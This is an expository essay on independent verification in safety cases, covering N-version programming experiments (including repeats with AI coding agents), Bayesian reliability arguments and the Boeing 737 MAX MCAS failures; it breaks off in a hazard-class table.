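# Independent verification in safety cases for learned and conventional control systems

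## What a safety case is and what independence means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers write safety cases for reactors, railways, aircraft, medical devices and, more recently, self-driving cars. An assessor, meaning a person or organisation that did not produce the case, then judges whether it holds.

Every check in a safety case depends on something, such as a sensor, a data set, a written specification or a team of engineers. If all the checks depend on the same thing, one error in it can defeat them all. Engineers knew about this problem long before machine learning, but it is harder with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, because they have no written rules that someone could read and check. Conventional assurance requires near-complete understanding of every critical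 part, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument connects the evidence to the top-level claim in steps, each of which derives a larger claim from smaller claims or from evidence.

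A safety case for a heated mattress that keeps patients warm during surgery might make the top claim that the mattress will not burn a patient in an operation of up to four hours (the figures here are invented). Two smaller claims support it: the heater switches off whenever the surface reaches 41 °C, and a surface at 41 °C or below does not burn skin within four hours. A log of 500 heating cycles supports the first, and clinical studies support the second. The argument is the reasoning that these two claims together are enough to establish the top claim. A critic can attack the argument even if both claims are true, for example by pointing out that a folded sheet might trap heat in a corner that the temperature sensor does not cover.

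Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, such as by testing whether the heater switches off at 41 °C. Validation means checking the requirements themselves, including whether 41 °C is the right limit. A mattress that switches off at exactly 41 °C every time passes verification, but it may still burn a patient with poor circulation. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) gives the usual slogans, "are we building the right system?" for validation and "are we building the system right?" for verification. Verification compares one document or artefact with another, so in principle people can do it with perfect accuracy. Validation has no such guarantee, because it compares a document with the world or with somebody's intentions.

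The difference matters for independence because rules often require independent checks for only one of the two. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and people independent of the developers must do the work for 33 of them. According to Rushby, all 71 concern verification. Other processes deal with errors in the requirements.

### Three kinds of independence

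"Independent" has at least three meanings in this field. Organisational independence means that the people who check a system did not build it and gain nothing from a particular answer. Evidence independence means that the data and methods used to check the system were not used to build it. Failure independence means that the failure of one part does not change the probability that another fails on the same input.

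Each of these kinds of independence can be present without the others. Suppose the mattress company hires an outside laboratory to repeat the heating tests with the company's own thermometer. The laboratory has no stake in the result, but if the thermometer reads two degrees low, both sets of tests are wrong by two degrees. Now suppose the company's own engineers collect new readings with a new thermometer. They want the product to ship, and they decide when to stop measuring. An outside laboratory with its own instruments would fix both problems, but the mattress would still have only one temperature sensor, and nothing else would stop the heater if that sensor slipped out of place.

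Failure independence is the most valuable of the three in risk calculations, because it lets engineers multiply probabilities. If two cut-outs each fail once in 1,000 demands, and fail independently, they fail together once in a million. But if the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. When a single cause makes supposedly separate parts fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. This can happen in software too, since even programs written by separate teams can fail on the same hard inputs. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor, a part that checks another part during operation and can block or replace its output.

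Aviation rules require whoever claims independence to prove it. *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of each other. If two sensors have an unexamined common cause of failure, their joint failure therefore counts as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic.

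Organisational independence has its own finer divisions. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes a standard for verification and validation, IEEE 1012, and IEEE (2005) distinguishes three parameters there. Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in development, who form their own understanding of the problem and who use their own test tools. Managerial independence requires that a separate organisation chooses what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence requires that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. The standard then grades five common arrangements:

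| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
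| Embedded | Developer's staff who check that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulators and standards generally require the classical arrangement where a fault could kill someone. According to IEEE, the weakness of internal checking is that it may rely on "the same assumptions or development environment that masked the error from the developers". Its advantage is that internal checkers already know the system, which outsiders need time to learn. The edition that IEEE (2025) lists as current covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. NASA uses the same three parameters for its own projects.

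Managerial and financial independence together amount roughly to organisational independence. Technical independence only partly provides evidence independence, because the standard lets checkers share the developers' system simulator if a second one would cost too much and they test the simulator first. None of the three concerns whether two parts of the finished system fail together, so a project can earn the top grade in all three even if its system depends on one sensor.

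Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried to measure the benefit of separating the verifier from the builder when both are coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own. They planted 46 faults in three software services. A verifier that started afresh, without the builder's conversation or tests, detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. A verifier based on another company's model added no further detections. Because the builder's programs were correct before the faults were planted, the experiment measured how thoroughly each set of tests covered the program. It did not measure how often two models misread a specification in the same way, so it does not settle whether using a different model for verification is worthwhile.

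### Why testing alone is not enough

A developer can show through testing alone that a system meets a modest safety target, but for the most dangerous failures the tests would have to run for too long to be practical.

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA requires such a condition to be so unlikely that it is not expected to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually take this to mean a rate of no more than about one per 10⁹ flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board.

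Littlewood and Strigini then ask how much a period of faultless operation can show. They assume that failures arrive at some constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so n failure-free hours justify only even odds of another n. The probability of lasting ten times as long is one in eleven. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer with no other information must first watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century.

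Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA using classical statistics. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 114,155 years, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate. They also examined whether fixing bugs as they were found would shorten the wait. Extrapolating from data on six real programs, they calculated that the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. The wait is this long because bugs that often cause failures are found early, leaving those that almost never do.

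Faster computers now let developers simulate vast amounts of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits of what testing can show. In their view, the doubt is now about whether the software that runs the tests is correct, and whether the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is right, is correct too. If the oracle is wrong in the same way as the system, it will pass the system's wrong outputs however many hours are simulated.

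### What prior assurance adds

Aircraft are certified and have a good safety record, so confidence in their safety must come mainly from something other than testing. It comes from prior assurance, which consists of design reviews, analysis, proofs, and the argument that connects them. These are meant to show that the system contains no dangerous faults, because a system without faults never fails, however long it runs.

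Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine that kind of confidence with test results. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, let q be the probability that it fails on any one demand. After n demands without failure, the probability of surviving m more is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The trouble is that nobody knows q. If q is large, the n clean demands would almost certainly have exposed it. If q is tiny, failure in the next m demands is unlikely. The worst value lies somewhere between, and Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that an assessor who uses it can never be too optimistic, whatever the true distribution of q. The assessor then needs to defend only one number, p. Putting values into their formula shows how much that number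 does:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Chance of surviving another n | Chance of surviving another 10n |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% | at least 97% | at least 93% |

Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with a staged approach called bootstrapping. A new aircraft type initially needs assurance for perhaps 10⁵ hours, which covers a small fleet's first year, rather than for 10⁹ hours. About 10⁴ hours of testing can support that if prior assurance is strong. The first year's safe operation then supports a second year with a larger fleet, and so on. Rushby thinks this plausibly explains, after the fact, why aircraft certification has worked.

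The method greatly reduces the testing needed, but it does so by relying more on the prior confidence p. As the prediction extends further into the future, the test results count for less and the guaranteed confidence falls back towards p, so testing cannot make up for a bad prior. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example of this limit. An assessor starts with 80% confidence in a self-driving vehicle, which then moves to new operating conditions and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises the conservative confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, where it levels off.

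One way to estimate p is from the track record of the development process. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten straight successes give 92%, which would be enough for the bottom row of the table. But the ten earlier products may have had undiscovered faults, and whether the eleventh resembles them is a matter of opinion. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence that its recommended practices work. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still asking what regulators should do about expensive safety analyses that turn out to be "so often wrong".

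The difficulty is worse for learned components. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how researchers have already applied bootstrapping to self-driving cars, using staged deployment to contain the risk while evidence builds up. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems with learned parts qualify for this kind of inference at all. The tenfold multiplier depends on good reasons to believe the system has no faults, and a network with millions of trained weights offers few that anyone can inspect.

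### A check that shares its maker's assumptions

If so much depends on prior confidence, it matters how much each check adds to it. If 100 of 1,000 systems contain a dangerous flaw, the prior probability of a flaw is 10%. A check that catches 90% of the flawed systems and never raises a false alarm will pass 10 flawed systems and all 900 sound ones. Of the 910 systems that pass, about 1.1% are flawed, so passing the check cuts the probability of a flaw by a factor of about nine.

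Now suppose that half the flaws stem from an assumption that the checkers share with the designers. The check misses all 50 of those. It finds 45 of the remaining 50 and misses 5, so 55 flawed systems pass along with the 900 sound ones, and a system that passes has about a 5.8% chance of being flawed. If the checkers share the assumption behind every flaw, the check catches none of them and the figure stays at 10%. In all three situations, the paperwork shows only that a competent team ran a check and the system passed.

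Repeating the check helps only if the repeat is independent of the first. A second check that finds 90% of flaws, and whose misses are unrelated to those of the first, would reduce the risk from 1.1% to about 0.1%. But if every check misses the same half of the flaws, the risk cannot fall below about 5.3%, however many checks are added, because the same 50 flawed systems pass every time.

The example treats the overlap as known, but in practice nobody has a list of the assumptions that designers and checkers share, and the 90% detection rate usually comes from flaws that somebody eventually found. An assessor cannot tell from a clean result alone whether the remaining risk is nearer 1% or 10%. The assessor also has to ask whose specification the checkers read, whose data they used and whose simulator they ran.

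### When one source may be enough

Independent checking takes time and money, and some systems do not need it. If the tolerable failure rate is not very low, ordinary testing can show directly that a system meets it. Some devices are also simple enough to test completely. A circuit with 16 on-off inputs and no memory has 65,536 possible input combinations, and a test rig can try them all in under two hours at a tenth of a second each. Someone must still supply the correct output for each combination.

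Butler and Finelli found a less obvious exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. Testing is otherwise hopeless because a system receives so many inputs in service. A flight control computer, for example, handles ten or more every second. If a system received one input a month, and testing each input took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach their target. They add that such slow systems rarely need real-time control.

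Mathematical proof offers another route, because a small separate program can check each step mechanically, even if the proof is long and came from a person or program that nobody trusts. The reader then has to trust the checker and the statement of the theorem, but not the proof's source. This largely answers the worry about mistakes inside a proof. Littlewood and Strigini considered another problem more fundamental: a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged that no such problems yet existed. Some reactor protection systems now come close, because engineers can in principle write them in a few lines of code with no operating system underneath. For such a system, one good proof may settle whether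 the code meets its specification, but people who know the reactor still have to judge whether the specification describes it correctly.

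## The Knight–Leveson experiment on whether separate programs fail separately

When neither proof nor testing can show that one program is safe enough, engineers can use N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, a computer runs all of them on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. A bug in one program then does no harm as long as most of the others get that input right.

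If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Based on this arithmetic, some supporters of the method proposed testing two programs against each other on huge numbers of inputs and treating agreement as proof of a correct answer. Others thought each program could be fairly unreliable, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists. Swedish State Railways was already using two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

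All of this assumed that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the first experiment designed to test that assumption statistically.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other.

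A program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The cases were different for each program, because a single shared set might have filtered out the faults that the programs had in common. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared each program's 241 output values on each input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. They estimated that a million unusual radar events like these would correspond to about twenty years of service.

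The programs were good. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. The original table lists failures for 21 programs and zeros for the other six, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) says that 24 had failures, which would leave only three without.

On 1,255 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed. To find out how many such inputs independence would predict, let P₀ be the probability that no program fails on an input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' individual failure rates. The probability that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Knight and Leveson did not print the expected count, but the rates in their table give about 127, a tenth of what they observed. For n tests and K observed coincidences, their test statistic was

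z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)) = 100.51.

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The excess is even larger for bigger groups. If the programs failed independently at the same rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million inputs. This happened on 704 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

Writing the programs far apart did not prevent shared failures either. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them too. Version 20 failed on fewer than 0.1% of inputs overall, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

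Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, when three points lie on a straight line, the angle is 180° at the middle point and zero at either end, but more than one student checked only for zero. Another shared fault was comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding can give the wrong result when the angles are nearly equal. Four students made this mistake, but it caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times. A shared fault affects a voter only when it makes programs fail on the same input.

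### The dispute with Avizienis

The most persistent critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the two people who proposed N-version programming. He and three former students argued that the experiment had relied on casual methods, inadequate testing and classroom programmers. Avizienis believed that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The UCLA group pointed to its own study, in which six pairs of programmers wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults the group removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

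In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published nearly five years after their first paper on the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. In their own data, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had made both fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its study, so nobody could check whether its programs failed independently. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Testing after acceptance found only five more faults in the UCLA programs, and two of them were again identical, as one would expect if ordinary testing removes individual mistakes before shared ones.

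A later NASA project gave stronger evidence. Four universities produced 20 programs with a method close to UCLA's, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the results. According to Knight and Leveson, the research team, which included one of their critics, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would reduce the overlap, but at the time nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson had claimed less than their opponents supposed. They concluded only that the programs did not fail independently in this one application, and that critical systems should not rely on N-version programming if their reliability analysis assumed independence.

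### Why hard inputs make programs fail together

The students in Virginia and California may have made similar mistakes because they had read the same textbooks, but a more general explanation holds even if the teams have no influence on each other. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) starts from the observation that some inputs are harder to handle than others. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of all the programs people might write to a given specification that would fail on x.

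Now pick two programs at random from this population. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the choice of one has no effect on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In service, nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The average difficulty E[θ] is the failure rate of a typical program, so (E[θ])² is the predicted rate at which two programs fail together if their failures are independent. The variance Var(θ) is the error in that prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

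A small amount of variation is enough to do great damage. Suppose 99% of inputs are easy and 1% are hard:

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | One program fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hard | 1% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| All, on average | 100% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Squaring the average failure rate gives a predicted joint failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The true rate is about 10⁻⁶, roughly 83 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs.

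When one program fails, the chance that the input is a hard one rises from 1% to 91%, because easy inputs so rarely cause failures. The second program's chance of failing on the same input therefore rises from about one in 9,100 to about one in 110. The same reasoning applies to dissimilar flight computers, or to a self-driving car's camera and radar systems, whenever the same conditions are hard for both.

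The formula describes an average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may do much better, and its two programs might even fail on entirely different inputs, but a developer cannot easily tell this in advance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that estimating θ for a new project would take a large number of independently written programs. In their view, two programs with failure rates of 10⁻³ each therefore do not justify a claim of 10⁻⁶ for the pair, and somebody has to measure the pair itself.

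### Different methods, and the beta factor

If both teams find the same inputs hard because they work in the same way, a developer could make them work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to such forced diversity, in which the developer might require different languages, algorithms or testing methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

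P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than independence would predict. If the two methods struggled with different 1% slices of the inputs and the table's other figures stayed the same, the joint rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹, nearly six times lower than the independent prediction. Littlewood makes the same point about redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. The gain depends on whether the methods find different inputs hard, and requiring two programming languages may not help with a problem that is hard because of its geometry.

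Engineers in industry often use a cruder tool, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause and so also disable its partner. If each of two components fails with probability p, both fail with probability roughly βp, as long as β is much larger than p. In the earlier example, the second cut-out failed in a tenth of the cases in which the first did, so β was 10%.

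Using a beta factor requires the assessor to state how much dependence to expect, but the number is difficult to choose. In the 1986 data, the average program failed about 700 times and the average pair failed together about 13 times, which gives a β of roughly 2%. An assessor who applied that figure to version 8 would have expected it to share about six of its 323 failures with version 20, but it shared all of them.

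Nobody can measure β directly for the most critical systems, because their joint failures are too rare to observe in any feasible test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for these systems, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

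### Why correlated versions can still help

Voting can still reduce failures when programs don't fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million tests. Knight and Leveson calculated that groups of three with majority voting would have averaged about 40 failures in a million, compared with about one if the programs had failed independently. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 15, whereas with independent failures the factor would have been several hundred. The programs in the NASA project showed a similar pattern, with an average failure rate of 0.6% for single programs and 0.02% for groups of three.

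Voting removes the mistakes that only one program in the group makes. Those were a large part of the total, so voting helped a good deal, but the shared mistakes got through. Reliability also varied widely around the average. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Adding two more programs to one of the six that never failed could not have improved its results on the inputs tested.

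Adding programs reduces the system's failure rate more slowly than it would if the programs failed independently. In one calculation, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs and an average failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per program. Bringing the rate for the whole system below 10⁻⁹ would take five programs if they failed independently, but 17 under their model. If there are inputs on which more than half of all possible programs would fail, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong answer on those inputs more likely, so beyond some point extra programs can make the system worse.

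Even when a second program improves safety, the developer might improve it more by spending the same money on better testing or proof of the first. Knight and Leveson complained that almost none of the university experiments had compared these two uses of the money.

### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

AI coding agents have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Ron and colleagues used them to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case screen and were then tested on a million random inputs.

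Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.20). The excess looks smaller than in 1986, partly because one very poor program inflated the expected number. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures among themselves, compared with 2.70 expected.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared failures to two of the 15 conditions, both about fitting three points inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle will cover them, so these programs could report that the points did not fit when they did. The specification was clear enough here, but the geometry was easy to get wrong. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to compare angles, and with rounded arithmetic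 two reasonable readings gave different answers in very close cases. A program that "failed" on those conditions had disagreed with the reference program, which itself reflects only one interpretation of the specification.

Changing the language or the supplier did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once. In 81 of the pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This was a fairly direct test of forced diversity, and the agents seem to have had the same weaknesses in every language.

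Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because a single program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and a vote easily overrules one bad member. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because two members with the same mistake outvote the third.

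*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study with less encouraging results. It tested twelve models, most of them small or well behind the current best, on 224 programming-contest problems. Among programs that passed a basic screen, 88% were fully correct on average, and voting among groups of five raised this to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%. Mixing models helped much more than changing the language or the prompt, but no combination beat the best single model. Nogueira and colleagues also found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 ways, mostly because they used overall quantities, such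 as the size of a grid, and did not account for how the values were arranged on it.

### Safety arguments with two legs

A safety case can use the same strategy as a voting system. One line of argument, or leg, might be a proof that the program meets its specification, and a second might be a long test without failures. If either is sound, the claim holds. Bloomfield and Littlewood applied the idea of program diversity to arguments of this kind in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

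A second leg, like a repeated check, cannot remove doubt about an assumption both legs depend on, such as the correctness of the specification.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, studied a simplified protection system whose safety case had two legs, testing and verification. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt remaining after the first by two-thirds. They also found that a second leg can sometimes reduce confidence in the claim, even if all its evidence is favourable.

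An example with invented figures shows how this apparent paradox can arise. A reactor protection system must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. There is a 10% chance that its designers misread the specification in a dangerous way. The testers took their expected answers from the designers, so if the designers misread it, the tests will always pass. If the designers read it correctly and the system only just meets its target, it has about an even chance of getting through 700 demands without a failure. A clean run of 700 is therefore twice as likely if the specification was misread, so the assessor should raise the probability of a misreading from 10% to 18% after seeing one.

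Testers who had worked out the expected answers for themselves would probably have caught the misreading, so a test run without failures would have been evidence that the program was correct. An assessor therefore needs to know where the expected answers came from before deciding how much weight to give such a run. Accordingly, Bloomfield and Rushby propose in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* different ways of combining confidence, depending on how far the supporting claims depend on each other.

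### When AI writes both the code and the tests

A coding agent that writes a program and then tests it is in the same position as those testers. If it misreads the specification, it can put the same mistake into the program and the expected answers, and every test will pass. A second agent does not necessarily solve this. If both agents' programs use the wrong circle and one provides the expected answers for the other, the comparison will show no error.

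In Sion and April's experiment, the problem was milder, with the builder leaving gaps in its tests. In one service, for example, it correctly made the keys that prevent duplicate payments specific to each user, but none of its tests covered this. When Sion and April planted a fault there, the builder's tests missed it every time. Overall, those tests caught 85.1% of the planted faults, against 95.4% for a fresh verifier running the same model. The other company's model caught no additional faults, possibly because it was a weaker tester.

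Before seeing any code, fresh verifiers wrote tests from the specification alone, and in 91% of runs they raised at least one question about what the specification meant. Such questions give a person the chance to settle the meaning early. A misreading that everyone shares is hard to find later by comparing programs.

All the verifiers' tests ran on the same harness, the software that executes tests and records the results. After the experiment, Sion and April discovered that their harness called every test without its arguments, so any test that needed arguments failed on every program, including the correct reference version. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid, and it affected both companies' models. They found it because a builder agent refused to change its correct program and pointed out the missing arguments.

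## The Boeing 737 MAX and a control law that relied on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. When the aircraft entered service in 2017, one of its control laws, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), used only one of these sensors on each flight. A control law is a rule, usually written in software, for turning sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. Faulty readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

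As far as investigators could tell, the software did what its specification required. The weakness was in the safety argument, which depended on an assumption from FAA guidance about how quickly pilots would react. Boeing had not tested that assumption with the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

### What MCAS was for

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward to make them fit. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings generate lift in front of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushes the nose up. Certification rules require that when a pilot flying by hand raises the nose, the pull needed on the control column must not decrease as the angle of attack increases. On the MAX, the extra lift reduced that pull, as John Rushby explains on his web page at the research institute SRI.

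MCAS restored the force by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed. It moved the stabiliser nose-down, then moved it back once the angle dropped. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

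The control law used only one sensor on each flight, alternating between the left and the right from one flight to the next, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff.

### How the design changed

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. This version activated only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high. Separate instruments measured the two, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor alone could not activate MCAS in level flight. The system could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

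In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing changed this design because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. An aircraft can stall at low speed without any unusual g-force, so Boeing stopped requiring unusual g-force for the system to activate. It also raised the limit on stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees, since a stabiliser has less effect at low speed. Together, these changes meant that one faulty sensor could cause the stabiliser to move about four times as far as before, and could do so in ordinary flight.

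Boeing engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. The tanker's pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the control column, which did not stop MCAS on the MAX.

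### Two flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and stayed on. MCAS did nothing at first because the flaps were extended. When the crew retracted them, all the conditions for MCAS to activate were met, and it pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

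A third pilot, who was in the cockpit but not flying, recognised what was happening. The captain used two cutout switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, restored the power, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings to maintenance staff but did not mention the cutout switches.

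The next day another crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610, with the same 20-degree error. MCAS activated once the flaps were up, the pilots reversed its effect with their switches, and about five seconds later it activated again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each activation until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

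On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right. No airliner climbs at such an angle, but MCAS only checked whether the reading was above its threshold. It pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this and fully countered a second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so he had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. The crew then used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim switches on the control wheel. The crew could then trim only with a hand-turned wheel, which becomes harder to move as speed increases. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed two brief electric trim corrections, which suggests the crew had restored power. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time.

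In the terms used earlier, MCAS passed verification but failed validation. Rushby argues on the same SRI page that the requirements and the design of the whole system were at fault, not the guidelines for civil aircraft software. A second team writing MCAS from the same specification would have produced a program that crashed the aircraft in the same way.

### How the hazard class allowed a single sensor

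Aircraft engineers classify each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. The usual limits are:

| Class | Effect | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ |
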